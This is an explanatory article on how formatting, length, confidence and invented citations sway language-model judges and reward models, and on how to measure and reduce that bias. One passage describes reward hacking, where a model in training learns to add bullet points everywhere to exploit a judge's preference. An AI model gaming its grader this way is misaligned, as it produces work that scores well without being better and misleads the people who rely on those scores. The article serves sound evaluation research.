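# Reducing presentation bias in graded answers: style normalization, reference answers, atomic checks and judge instructions

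## How presentation changes a grade

A language-model judge is a language model that grades answers, usually ones written by other language models. It receives a question, one or more answers and grading instructions, and returns a score or a verdict. Developers use judges because reading thousands of open-ended answers by hand is slow and expensive, and older automatic metrics, which measure how closely an answer matches a reference text, work badly on questions with many good answers. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) called the practice "LLM-as-a-judge" in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They found that GPT-4, the strongest judge they tried, agreed with human graders more than 80% of the time, about as often as the human graders agreed with each other.

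Judges can give an answer a higher grade because it has headings, is long, reads smoothly or sounds confident, even when its claims are no better. Presentation bias is a change in the grade that presentation causes when the content is the same and the task does not ask for that presentation.

### How judges grade, and where the grades go

In pairwise grading, the judge compares two answers to one question and picks the better one or declares a tie. In pointwise grading, it scores a single answer. Zheng and colleagues point out drawbacks of both methods. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, so ten systems make 45 pairings and a hundred make 4,950. Pointwise grading avoids this growth, but its scores can miss small differences between two good answers and tend to change more than pairwise verdicts when another model replaces the judge.

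Many benchmarks consist of such grades. In AlpacaEval, for instance, a judge compares a model's outputs with those of a fixed baseline model, and the model's win rate determines its place on a leaderboard. Developers also use judges to choose between two versions of their own system. The grades also serve as rewards in training, where a model learns to produce whatever scores well. Arena, the team behind the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, wrote in October 2024 that most language models are trained this way, with a judge or a reward model used as a substitute for human preference.

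A reward model is similar to a judge but outputs only a number. If it gives two answers the scores s₁ and s₂, the usual formula (the Bradley–Terry model) puts the probability that the first answer beats the second at σ(s₁ − s₂), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Suppose bullet points add one point to any answer's score. If two answers are equally good but only one has bullet points, that one wins 73% of the time instead of 50%. This distorts the ranking on a leaderboard. It does more damage in training, because the model being trained will learn to use bullet points everywhere, a failure called reward hacking.

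### The Denver question

Take a question with a short factual answer: why does pasta cook more slowly in Denver? Answer A is plain, hedged and right:

> I think it's the altitude. Air pressure is lower in Denver, so water boils there at roughly 95 °C instead of 100 °C, and pasta takes longer to cook in cooler water. It might take a few more minutes, though that probably depends on the pasta.

Answer B is handsome, certain and wrong:

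> **Why Pasta Cooks Slowly in Denver**
>
> - **Boiling point:** Water boils at exactly 100 °C everywhere on Earth.
> - **The real cause:** Denver's thin air carries heat away from the pot much faster.
>
> **Bottom Line**
>
> - Rapid heat loss is what slows your pasta. There is no doubt about it.

Pressure sets the temperature at which water boils, so a pot that loses more heat needs a bigger flame but boils at the same temperature. Answer B is therefore wrong about the one fact that matters. Researchers deliberately create similar answers to the one in B. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) instructs a model to rewrite an incorrect answer with complete certainty while keeping its factual claim, and to format a math solution like a textbook while keeping any errors.

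A judge that picks B may have made either of two errors, and the choice of remedy depends on which. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them formally. Write q for the qualities of an answer that bear on the task and z for its other attributes, such as tone, verbosity and formatting. A sound grade is a function f(q) alone. A biased judge in effect computes f(q, z), so its grade shifts systematically when z changes and q stays the same. A judge that misestimates q, because it lacks the knowledge or reasons badly, makes a plain judgment error. Presenting both answers in the same plain prose would show which error occurred, because a judge that has the physics wrong would still pick B, while one swayed by the headings and tone would switch to A.

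### Kinds of presentation

Five kinds come up again and again in the research. Each can be attached to the same claim.

| Presentation | "Water boils near 95 °C in Denver", with that feature |
|---|---|
| Markdown | **Boiling point (Denver):** ≈ **95 °C** |
| Length | If you heat a pot of water in a city such as Denver, the temperature at which that water comes to the boil will turn out to be somewhere near 95 °C. |
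| Fluency (here, the lack of it) | In Denver the water it boils near of 95 °C. |
| Confidence | Water in Denver unquestionably boils near 95 °C. |
| Authority | Water boils near 95 °C in Denver (*Handbook of Mountain Cookery*, vol. 2). |

Markdown is the simple markup that chat systems use for headings, lists and bold type. The literature often calls a preference for attractive formatting "beauty bias" and a preference for length "verbosity bias". The handbook in the last row does not exist. Researchers typically invent a citation in these tests to see whether its presence alone changes the verdict. Emotional tone is another presentation feature, although fewer real answers sound cheerful or fearful.

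When a judge scores several criteria at once, clear formatting or polished writing can raise the scores for unrelated criteria. Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, reports that Google guidance calls this a halo effect. Answer B, for example, might well earn a high mark for clarity and then an undeserved one for accuracy.

### Why a judge responds to presentation

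Presentation affects grades partly because of the data judges learn from. Reward models train on pairs of answers in which people have marked the one they prefer. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) counted features in 2,500 such pairs from the training data of four open reward models. When only one answer used lists, people had preferred it 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, 54.4% of the time.

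The annotators were not necessarily wrong, since a well-organized answer is often better. But a model that learns to prefer lists can apply that preference regardless of what the lists contain. Bharadwaj and colleagues then built pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature at a time. Across the five features they studied, the presence of more of a feature had a correlation of +0.36 with the reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's choices. Very little data may be enough to create such a bias. The experiments in *From Lists to Emojis* produced significant format bias when less than 1% of the training data was biased. For the big commercial judges, this explanation is still an inference, because their makers do not publish the training data.

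Presentation also affects grades because it is easier to detect than error. A bold heading is visible in the text, but the judge has to recall and apply some physics to recognize that "water boils at exactly 100 °C everywhere on Earth" is false. Having the knowledge is not always enough, either. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 misgraded answers to elementary math problems it could solve when asked separately, because the answers it was grading misled it.

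*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) studied this with factual questions. Judges saw either the answer alone or the answer with the reasoning that led to it. On one set, where only 23.2% of the answers were right, a small judge, Qwen3-8B, passed 57.8% of the answers when it saw them alone and 88.0% when it also saw the fluent reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5's pass rate fell from 43.0% to 18.8%, which suggests that it used the reasoning to find mistakes. Reasoning is partly content, so this is not a clean test of style. In a closer test, interrupting coherent reasoning with true but irrelevant sentences made nearly all the judges more likely to reject the answer. Polish can sway strong judges too. When the reasoning came from a more capable model, DeepSeek-V3.1, every judge accepted more wrong answers than before.

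### What the early studies found

The first measurements date from 2023, when Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained numbered lists and put a reworded copy of each list in front of the original. This made the answers longer without adding information. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 rated the padded version higher in 91.3% of cases, while GPT-4 did so in 8.7%.

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 write answers to 40 general questions, controlling their length and mistakes, and then had people and models compare the answers in pairs. As a judge, GPT-4 rated answers of about 100 words with several minor factual errors above correct answers of about 50 words. Crowd workers did the same, while a smaller panel of experts rated the two equally. GPT-4 sometimes preferred a longer answer with major errors even after noting errors in that answer in its written explanation. Missed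 errors therefore can't fully explain the preference, since a judge may find a mistake and still give it too little weight.

Studies in 2024 identified more biases. Chen et al. (2024) found that fake authority and attractive formatting could sway both human and model judges. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang et al., 2024) catalogued twelve judge biases. Their effects were larger on a set of everyday user requests than on factual questions, probably because the competing answers to those requests were closer in quality, so a small bias could change the verdict. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer et al., 2025), first circulated in 2024, concluded that judges put style ahead of factuality and safety. Leaderboards also began to correct for presentation in 2024. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced a statistical adjustment for length, and LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) made a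 similar adjustment for length and markdown on Chatbot Arena, where the votes come from people.

Newer judges are still biased, but in partly different ways. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested five models from 2026 and found that the order of the answers hardly affects them any more. They penalize padding, which GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded, so heavily that they can prefer the worse answer when the better one is padded. Their reactions to emotional tone and invented citations have not weakened. Markdown also still affects grades, and was the dominant bias for four of five judges in *Judging the Judges* (2026).

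### Where presentation is part of the answer

Presentation should sometimes count toward a grade. If a user asks for the boiling points of water in five cities as a table, an answer without a table has failed part of the task. Layout matters in code because a programmer has to read it later, and because indentation in Python changes what the program does. Whether an explanation helps a lay reader depends on its tone and style, and Lukassen and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to such judgments.

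Hedges are difficult to edit because they can be style or content. Answer A opens with "I think", which is mostly style, but it closes by saying that the extra cooking time probably depends on the pasta, which reports real uncertainty. An editor who deletes both hedges changes what A claims. "There is no doubt about it" in answer B also affects content, because it expresses unjustified certainty, and a grader may fairly mark B down for that.

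Length, too, can be either a source of bias or a legitimate reason for a higher grade. The judging prompt that Wu and Aji used listed "level of detail" among its criteria, so a judge that favoured longer answers was partly applying its instructions. LMSYS concede that length may correlate with real quality, as when an answer to a reasoning problem shows its steps, and their adjustment cannot separate the two. Any remedy that suppresses presentation can therefore remove signal along with bias. Over-correction occurs when a grading procedure penalizes a presentation that improves the answer or that the task asked for.

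One way to locate the boundary is to use human graders as the standard. Bharadwaj and colleagues argue that a good judge should choose the more heavily styled answer about as often as human graders do, which need not be half the time. This works only if the human graders are worth copying, and the crowd workers who preferred long answers with errors in them are a reason for caution. It is safer to decide before grading which features of presentation the task calls for, and to treat the rest as noise. If the Denver question had come from a cook who wanted a checklist for the kitchen wall, B's bullets would deserve some credit, though its physics would still be wrong.

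### Five places to intervene

Two of the common remedies change the text before the judge sees it. Stripping formatting removes B's headings, bullets and bold type but leaves its sentences unchanged. Style normalization goes further by having a model rewrite both answers in one style, which should also remove B's confident tone without changing its claims.

With the first method, the judge also receives a reference answer, taken as correct, which states that water in Denver boils near 95 °C. Grading by atomic criteria replaces the question "which answer is better?" with yes-or-no checks such as "does the answer state that water boils below 100 °C in Denver?". Telling the judge to ignore style changes only its instructions, adding a sentence or two that ask it to disregard formatting, length and tone.

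Some of these remedies reduce the effect of style, while others supply facts the judge lacks. If a judge accepts the incorrect physics in answer B, it will still accept it after the formatting is removed, after the answer is rewritten in a neutral style, or when told strictly to ignore style. A reference answer can supply the missing fact, as can an atomic check that includes it.

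## Measuring a judge's presentation bias before and after a fix

Well-formatted answers are often better answers, so a judge can agree with people most of the time and still be biased: it may reach the right verdict by way of the headings. To find out whether a fix has worked, one has to vary the presentation while keeping the content the same. The procedure is as follows:

1. Build matched pairs, in which two answers make the same claims in different presentations.
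2. Have people check that the content really is the same.
3. Show each pair to the judge twice, once in each order.
4. Compute the signed bias score on these pairs, and the flip rate on ordinary ones.
5. Ask people to choose between the same answers.
6. Apply the fix and run the judge again on the same pairs.

### Building and checking the pairs

A matched pair for the Denver question could start from this answer:

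> I think it's the altitude. Water boils at roughly 95 °C in Denver, so pasta takes longer to cook.

Its partner would be:

> **Likely cause: altitude**
>
> - Water boils at roughly **95 °C** in Denver
> - Pasta therefore takes longer to cook

The second version replaces "I think" with "likely" and keeps "roughly". If it had dropped either word, the two answers would differ in certainty as well as layout, and nobody could tell which difference affected the judge's grade.

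Language models usually write such pairs, and they make mistakes, so people should read at least a sample. Zhou and colleagues asked two PhD students to check 100 rewritten pairs. The students judged that the rewrite had the intended feature and was otherwise faithful in 95% of pairs, and that the same answer was still better, leaving that feature aside, in 97%. Formatting did worst on the second check, with the same answer still better in 14 of 16 pairs, a small sample. The automatic filter caught one rewrite that should only have made the weaker reply to a user's message, "I want to argue with you", look better, but instead turned it into a useful guide to debating. Formatting probably encourages such additions because a heading needs text beneath it.

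The pairs with the largest effects deserve the closest reading. When Lukassen and colleagues tested answers rewritten in an emotional tone, some rewrites changed almost every judge's verdict, while others changed almost none. Either the items with the largest effects are hard for any judge, or their rewrites changed more than the tone. Only human judgments of the same items could show which explanation is right.

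### The signed bias score

Order matters because a judge may prefer whichever answer comes first. If the markdown version always comes first, a judge that always picks the first answer gets a markdown score of +1.00. With the order reversed, it gets −1.00. The average is 0, which is correct because this judge has no preference for markdown.

Suppose 50 pairs in both orders give 100 verdicts, of which 80 favour markdown, 12 favour prose and 8 are ties. Then

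signed bias score = (80 − 12) / 100 = +0.68.

Ties stay in the denominator. If the judge has no option to declare a tie, a fair judge will split its verdicts about evenly and still score near 0. In pointwise grading, the judge scores each version alone, so order has no effect, and the version with the higher score counts as the one it favours.

Now suppose that after a fix the same pairs give 55 verdicts for markdown, 33 for prose and 12 ties. The score has fallen to +0.22. It is best to rerun the old setup on the same day as the new one, because providers sometimes put a newer model behind an old name, and a baseline from three months ago may have come from a different judge.

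A bad judge can also score 0, for example by calling every pair a tie or by preferring markdown on half the questions and prose on the other half.

### The flip rate

The flip rate is the share of verdicts that change when one answer's presentation changes. It uses ordinary pairs, in which the two answers differ in content, and the judge compares each pair before and after the change. Ye and colleagues used this method in their 2024 benchmark, CALM, but reported the share of verdicts that stayed the same, which they called the robustness rate. The flip rate is one minus that figure.

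Judges also change their minds for no reason. If 36 of 200 verdicts change after one answer gets markdown, the flip rate is 18%, but perhaps 10 of the 200 would have changed anyway had the judge seen the original prompt twice. Ye and colleagues measured this repeatability separately. Lukassen and colleagues subtract it:

excess = flip rate after the change − flip rate on a plain repeat = 18% − 5% = 13 points.

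A judge's measured position bias can shrink considerably after subtracting the verdict changes that occur when the same prompt is repeated. In one set of tests, swapping the two answers changed about 15% of Claude Haiku 5.5's verdicts, while resending the same prompt changed about 9%, so swapping added only about 6 points.

The excess underestimates the effect of presentation, because a chance reversal sometimes undoes a reversal that the presentation caused. For example, if chance alone would reverse 10 of 100 verdicts, a cue alone would reverse 20, and the two act independently, then about two verdicts are reversed twice and end up unchanged. The experimenter sees 26 changes, subtracts 10, and gets 16 instead of 20. The difference is negligible for a judge that nearly always repeats its verdicts.

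Even a real excess can be too small to matter, so Lukassen and colleagues call an excess a bias only if its whole 95% confidence interval lies above 5 points. They describe this margin as a judgment call and also report their counts for margins of 2 and 10 points.

When a judge moves toward markdown on some questions and away from it on others, the shifts cancel out in the signed score but still count in the flip rate. The flip rate doesn't show which way the judge moved, so a test should report both measures.

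### A baseline for five judges

*Judging the Judges*, by the independent researcher Sadman Kabir Soumik, is the fullest published example of the matched-pair design. The dataset starts from 50 questions, ten each in math, coding, factual questions, instruction following and creative writing. For each question, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote one answer in markdown and the same content in plain prose. The markdown answer always came first in the first version, but a revision added the same pairs in reverse order, so the scores below average over both orders.

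Other pairs test length and position. The length pairs compare a base answer, 64 words on average, with a 178-word expansion that elaborates without adding facts. The position pairs show the judge the same text twice.

| Judge | Markdown over prose | In math | In creative writing | Longer over shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +1.00 | +0.25 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.95 | +0.40 | +0.24 |
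| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | +1.00 | 0.00 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | +0.25 | +0.10 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | +0.35 | −0.45 | −0.04 |

Llama was the only judge for which length mattered more than markdown, and the difference was small. Position bias was at most 0.04 for every judge, but this was an easy test because a judge can detect that two texts are identical and return a tie. On 400 real comparisons in the same study, Gemini 2.5 Pro returned 12 ties when it was given each pair once. The count rose to 54 when Soumik treated every disagreement between the two orders as a tie, so showing both orders is still worthwhile.

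Length bias differs between judges in direction as well as size. Three judges preferred the longer answer, Claude Sonnet 4 leaned toward the shorter one, and GPT-4o was close to neutral. In 16 of the 50 length pairs, the "expanded" answer was actually shorter than the original, so scoring by label would have counted those verdicts backwards. Soumik therefore uses the actual length of each answer. One passage of the paper still says that all the judges prefer concise answers, apparently left over from an earlier calculation that used the labels.

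The preference for markdown is generally strong in math and factual questions and weak in creative writing. Soumik suggests that lists and headings may help readers of technical answers, in which case part of the score is not bias. GPT-4o's almost neutral overall score of +0.10 is the average of +0.40 for factual questions, +0.35 each for math and instruction following, −0.15 for coding and −0.45 for creative writing. Someone who uses GPT-4o to grade only stories should therefore expect a preference against markdown, despite the positive overall score. Each topic has only ten questions, so small differences between topics mean little.

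To see whether people share the preference, Soumik and a volunteer chose between the two versions of 30 pairs. One picked markdown 63% of the time and the other 50%, an average of 57%. They agreed with each other on 53% of the pairs, barely more than chance. On the same pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro favored markdown in 97% of its verdicts, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 90%, Claude Sonnet 4 in 83%, Llama in 73% and GPT-4o in 53%. Soumik excluded a third annotator, who clicked "Response 1" for all 30 pairs. Because the order was random, those clicks amounted to 14 choices for markdown and 16 for prose.

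These percentages understate how much Llama differs from the people. Llama chose prose only 3% of the time and declared ties for the rest, while the people never declared a tie. Llama's signed score is +0.70, compared with +0.14 for the people and +0.13 for GPT-4o. A fix should bring a judge's score close to the human score, and a score well below that means the fix overcorrected.

The numbers are a baseline only for 2025, because Soumik ran the experiments between April and June of that year and all five judges now have successors. The pairs compare markdown with plain prose, so they don't test the effect of tables alone or of how densely an answer uses bold type. There were only two annotators, one of them the author, and their 57% has a margin of error of about 13 points either way. They also saw the markdown rendered as headings and bullets, whereas a language model reads the symbols.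 Still, even 70%, the top of that margin, would be far below the figures for the two Gemini models and Claude, so the margin of error is unlikely to account for the gap for those three.

### When the worse answer gets the better presentation

Matched pairs don't measure how many correct verdicts the bias overturns. Their answers are equally good, so a preference for bullets can decide the verdict. When the bulleted answer is wrong and the plain one is right, the difference in quality can outweigh that preference. With the one-point bonus for bullets from the Bradley–Terry example, a plain answer that is better by two points wins 73% of the time instead of 88%.

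In Soumik's study, the judge with the strongest markdown bias was also the most accurate on LLMBar, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is clearly better and the other has superficially attractive distractions. That judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right on 83.5% of the pairs, while GPT-4o, which had the weakest bias of the five judges, was right on 73.4%. The comparison is loose because LLMBar's distractions are not mainly markdown, but it suggests that some judges use formatting largely to break ties.

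A direct test gives the worse answer the attractive presentation and takes it away from the better one. In the Denver case, this means comparing a plain version of the correct answer with a wrong one that has headings and bullets. JudgeBiasBench (Zhou et al., March 2026) does this on a large scale. It starts with pairs of answers for which people had already marked the better one, 500 for each of twelve biases. For the style biases, Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote both answers, removing the feature from the better one and adding it to the worse one. Except in the length test, Zhou and colleagues used only pairs in which the worse answer was at most twice as long as the better one. They then had a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judge the rewritten pairs and kept only those on which it still agreed with the human choice, which left 304 pairs for formatting, 291 for length and 351 for confident tone.

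Their measure, the bias sensitivity rate, counts only pairs that the judge got right before the rewrite:

bias sensitivity rate = correct verdicts that became wrong / verdicts that were correct originally.

This leaves out plain judgment errors, such as getting the physics of the Denver question wrong. The table gives the rates for seven of the 18 judges. The last one listed is a reward model.

| Judge | Formatting | Length | Confident tone |
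|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22.1% | 11.2% | 5.9% |
| o4-mini | 13.7% | 30.5% | 10.3% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 12.2% | 13.0% | 9.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 22.4% | 41.2% | 17.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 41.1% | 66.0% | 35.3% |
| Prometheus-7B-V2.0 | 53.2% | 51.2% | 68.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 20.4% | 15.5% | 6.3% |

So the preference for formatting does make even fairly strong judges lose correct verdicts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost more of them to formatting than to any of the other eleven biases. Prometheus, a model trained specifically to judge, did much worse than the general-purpose models of its time. A judge's accuracy on the original pairs was a poor predictor of how well it resisted the biases. Two reward models were each right on about 83% of those pairs, but one lost 11.4% of its correct verdicts across the biases and the other lost 23.3%.

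The rates for formatting are probably too low. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did the filtering, is also the judge with the strongest markdown bias in Soumik's experiment. When formatting led it to choose the worse answer, the filter discarded the pair as if its quality order had changed. The 196 discarded formatting pairs may therefore include some of the best test cases.

Chance, by contrast, inflates the measure, which isn't corrected for verdicts that would have changed on a plain repeat. Zhou and colleagues report changes in both directions, which helps gauge this effect. Over all twelve biases, 1,087 of GPT-3.5 Turbo's verdicts went from right to wrong and 118 from wrong to right, a difference that chance can't explain. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the counts were 384 and 291. That difference is still statistically significant, but a good part of Claude's overall rate of 10.2% may be instability or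 a side effect of the rewriting.

A bigger gap in the design is that the feature always sits on the worse answer. A judge that dislikes the feature then looks robust. To avoid this, Lukassen and colleagues put padding and invented citations on either answer in turn. The figures are medians for five judges from 2026:

| Feature | Accuracy before | Feature on the worse answer | Feature on the better answer |
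|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | 97% | 98% | 85% |
| Invented citation | 67% | 89% | 31% |

A benchmark with citations only on the worse answers would have recorded a large improvement, even though the citations still influenced these judges. The judges penalized cited answers, while the benchmark's designers expected them to favor such answers. It is debatable whether this is a bias, since the citations were fake, some were implausible, and distrusting a fake source may be good sense. The padding result is harder to defend, because the padded answer was still the better one. Any test of a fix should put the feature on the better answer in half the pairs. Lukassen and colleagues did not test markdown, so their study does not show how the judges of late 2026 treat it.

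### Catching over-correction

To catch over-correction, the test set needs control pairs in which the longer or more formatted answer really is better.

*Judging the Judges* has 25 such pairs for length. Each sets a complete answer, 485 words on average, against the same answer cut off at a sentence boundary after roughly 40% of its length. All five judges handled them well before any fix: three chose the complete answer every time, GPT-4o in 96% of cases and Llama in 88%. Together with the padded pairs, the controls separate several kinds of judge:

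| Judge | Padded against original | Complete against cut |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers length as such | Picks the padded answer | Picks the complete answer |
| Responds to quality | Calls a tie or picks the original | Picks the complete answer |
| Ignores both length and completeness | No preference | Right about half the time |
| Over-corrected | Picks the original | Often picks the cut answer |

The last row is an addition to Soumik's scheme and is the one to check after a fix. An over-corrected judge and one that responds to quality can look the same on the padded pairs because both pick the original, so the controls are needed to distinguish them.

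These controls are easy to pass, though. An answer missing more than half its text is obviously incomplete, so even a judge moderately biased against length could pass. A harder control would leave out one sentence the user needs, such as the one about how many extra minutes the pasta takes.

The dataset has no equivalent for formatting, so anyone testing a formatting fix has to write their own controls. These could include requests that name a format (a table of boiling points in five cities, a checklist for the kitchen wall) and code whose indentation matters. One answer follows the request and the other gives the same facts in a paragraph. If a judge chose the table before the fix and is indifferent afterwards, it has lost a useful preference. These controls matter most for a fix that strips formatting, because stripping can bring the bias score on matched pairs close to 0 simply by making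 the two answers nearly identical.

### How many pairs

Fifty matched pairs are enough to detect a large bias but too few to measure a small improvement. With 80 verdicts for markdown, 12 for prose and 8 ties, the 95% margin of error on the +0.68 is about 0.13 if all 100 verdicts are independent. They usually aren't, because each pair of answers is judged twice, once in each order. If the judge always gives the same verdict in both orders, there are effectively only 50 observations and the margin is 0.19. Resampling whole pairs, with both orders kept together, gives an interval that accounts for this dependence.

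For accuracy on ordinary or control pairs, the comparison before and after a fix depends on the verdicts that changed between right and wrong. Let b be the number of pairs the judge got right before and wrong after, and c the number it got wrong before and right after. McNemar's test uses only these:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c),

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. In one of Soumik's comparisons on 400 pairs, a change of procedure lost Gemini 2.5 Flash 12 correct verdicts and gained it 31. That is a net gain of 4.75 points, with χ² = 18² / 43 = 7.5, clearly significant. The same change lost GPT-4o 30 and gained it 39, a net gain of 2.25 points with χ² = 0.9. GPT-4o may have improved a little, but 400 pairs can't show it. Soumik puts the smallest change that 400 pairs can reliably detect at 4 to 5 points.

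For planning, a standard approximation is

n ≈ 7.85 × d / δ²,

where n is the number of pairs, d the share of pairs on which correctness changes in either direction, and δ the net change in accuracy one wants to detect. The constant gives an 80% chance of finding a real change at the 5% level.

| Net change to detect | If 10% of pairs change | If 20% of pairs change |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | about 310 pairs | about 630 |
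| 3 points | about 870 | about 1,740 |
| 2 points | about 1,960 | about 3,930 |

A pilot run of about 100 pairs gives a rough estimate of d. The same formula works for the signed bias score if d is instead the variance of the change in each pair's score, with each score averaged over both orders. With a variance of 0.3, detecting a drop of 0.20 takes about 60 matched pairs, and detecting a drop of 0.05 takes about 940.

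Control pairs need the same calculations, and people tend to include too few of them. One fix Soumik tried lowered the number of controls Gemini 2.5 Pro judged correctly from 25 out of 25 to 22. This could be the start of over-correction, but an exact McNemar test gives p = 0.25, so it could just as well be chance.

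## Stripping markdown, or adjusting scores for formatting and length

A program can count headings, bold phrases, list items and words without interpreting the answer's content, which makes two simple remedies possible. Stripping removes the formatting before the judge sees the answer. Adjustment leaves the text unchanged, estimates how much formatting and length affected the verdicts, and subtracts that effect from the scores.

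### A converter, rule by rule

A markdown converter applies fixed rules, so it always converts the same answer the same way. Unlike a language model asked to rewrite the answer, it can't add a claim, but it can destroy one, so the rules need to be written carefully.

| Element | Sensible rule | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headings | Delete the marks, leave the words on their own line | The wording | The level of each heading |
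| Bold and italics | Delete the asterisks | The wording | Emphasis, including on a warning |
| Bullets | Delete the bullet, keep the line break | The items and their order | Which sub-point belongs to which point |
| Numbered lists | Leave the numbers | The order, and references such as "repeat step 2" | Almost nothing |
| Tables | Write each row as a line that repeats the column names | Every value with its label | Easy comparison down a column |
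| Code | Leave it alone | Everything, including indentation | Nothing |
| Formulas | Leave the source text alone | Everything | Nothing |
| Links | Keep the linked words, delete the address | The name of the source | The means of checking it |

The converter should find code and formulas first and set them aside, because they contain characters that look like markdown. In Python, `#` opens a comment, and a heading rule that deletes it breaks the code. Arithmetic in ordinary text has the same problem. The rule for italics turns `2*3*4` into `234`, and deleting the caret from `10^3` gives `103`. Deleting only the tildes from `~~100~~ 95 °C` restores the number the writer crossed out. A rule that deletes every tilde also turns `~95 °C` into `95 °C`, which makes an approximate value look exact.

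A proper markdown parser recognizes code blocks but still reads `2*3*4` as italics. A simple safeguard is to list the numbers in each answer before and after conversion and inspect any answer whose list changed.

A crude converter damages tables most. If it deletes only the dividing lines, a table of boiling points becomes "City Boiling point Denver 95 °C La Paz 88 °C", and with more columns nobody could match the values to their labels. Repeating the labels for each row, as in "City: Denver. Boiling point: 95 °C.", is tedious to read but keeps all the information.

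### What stripping leaves behind

These rules turn answer B to the Denver question into this:

> Pasta undoubtedly cooks slowly in Denver because the thin air carries heat away from the pot much faster. The boiling point isn't the cause, since water boils at exactly 100 °C everywhere on Earth.

The headings no longer stand out and the bullets are gone, but all 47 words and the confident tone remain. The text also still reads like a list, because each short line opens with a label and a colon. Deleting every label would go too far, because a heading such as "Above 2,000 metres" limits everything beneath it. "Bottom Line" could be cut without loss, but no simple rule separates the two cases.

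*Judging the Judges* and JudgeBiasBench provide good evidence that judges have a formatting bias, but only indirect evidence of how much stripping markdown would reduce it. *Judging the Judges* reports markdown scores as high as +0.76, which suggests a large bias. But a language model wrote the plain answers in those pairs as prose, without the stray labels or fragments that stripping can leave behind. JudgeBiasBench also used a model to remove the formatting.

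We can test the converter by running both answers in each matched pair from the previous section through it and judging them again. The prose version should be unchanged, so any remaining bias score comes from what the converter left of the markdown version. A positive score means the judge still favors the labels and short lines. A negative score means stripping has made the answer less appealing to the judge, which is quite possible because a stripped list is neither good markdown nor good prose. In that case, systems that write in markdown would lose points for damage the converter did.

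Stripping also hides any format the task asked for, such as a table of five cities. One solution is to split the grade, so that a program checks the original answer for a table with five rows and the judge grades the facts in the stripped text. This works for explicit requests, but not when a table was simply the best way to answer. In that case, stripping hides a real difference in quality.

### Taking style out of the score

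Adjustment adds terms for presentation to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(X beats Y) = σ(β_X − β_Y + γ₁·length + γ₂·headings + γ₃·lists + γ₄·bold)

X and Y are the two systems that wrote the answers, and β is each system's strength. The four features are differences between the two answers, such as how many more headings X's answer has. Each γ measures how strongly its feature affects verdicts. Logistic regression finds the values of β and γ that make the observed verdicts most probable, and the adjusted ranking uses only β.

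Suppose X beats Y 65% of the time. That is a lead of 0.62 in log-odds, the scale inside σ. If the regression attributes 0.50 of this lead to bold type and lists, 0.12 remains, and X would win about 53% of the time if both models' answers had the same amount of bold type and lists.

Estimating that split requires enough variation in the data. If X always uses bold type, Y never does, and there are no other systems, then any division of the lead between β and γ fits the verdicts equally well. A developer comparing two versions of one product can easily run into this problem. It is less likely on a leaderboard, which compares many systems that each format some answers more heavily than others.

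Length-controlled AlpacaEval adjusts scores only for length. It models the judge's preference as a function of the difference in length between two answers, then predicts which answer the judge would prefer if both were equally long. For Chatbot Arena, LMSYS (2024) also adjusted for headings, bold type and lists.

A difference of 20 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) matters more between short answers than between long ones. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, therefore divide the difference in length by the sum of the two lengths. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02 on this scale, and answers of 20 and 40 tokens by 0.33. The same ratio is cruder for bold type, because when one answer has no bold phrases, the ratio is 1 whether the other has one or forty.

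In the Denver pair, the answers have 46 and 47 words, so a length adjustment would do practically nothing. In its original markdown, answer B has four bold phrases and three bulleted lines, counting the one under "Bottom Line", while A has neither. A script that counts heading marks finds none in B, because its two headings are bold lines. The formula also has no term for the sentence "There is no doubt about it."

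The adjustment changed the Chatbot Arena ranking noticeably. GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most frontier models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place. Li and colleagues found that length had by far the largest effect, with markdown second. Most of the language-model judges in *Judging the Judges* showed the reverse pattern. The two methods differ, so the comparison is rough, but it is reason enough not to adjust a judge's scores with coefficients fitted to human votes.

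### How the Arena adjusts now

Arena, the company that runs the leaderboard (formerly LMArena), still uses this approach. Its *FAQ* describes the ranking as a Bradley–Terry model with additional features for style control. The company has also released the code as an open-source package, Arena-Rank, so anyone with a table of verdicts can fit the same kind of model.

Leaderboards now adjust for more features. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added the number of emojis and a five-level rating of sentiment, from very negative to very positive, after newer models had become more emotionally expressive. The *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025), on Scale AI's competing leaderboard, adjusts for length, markdown and how long an answer took to load.

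The regression can also adjust for biases unrelated to style. In 2026 Arena began turning some ordinary chats into comparisons between two models. Users in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model used earlier in the conversation. In May, Arena added a feature to the regression for each bias, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*.

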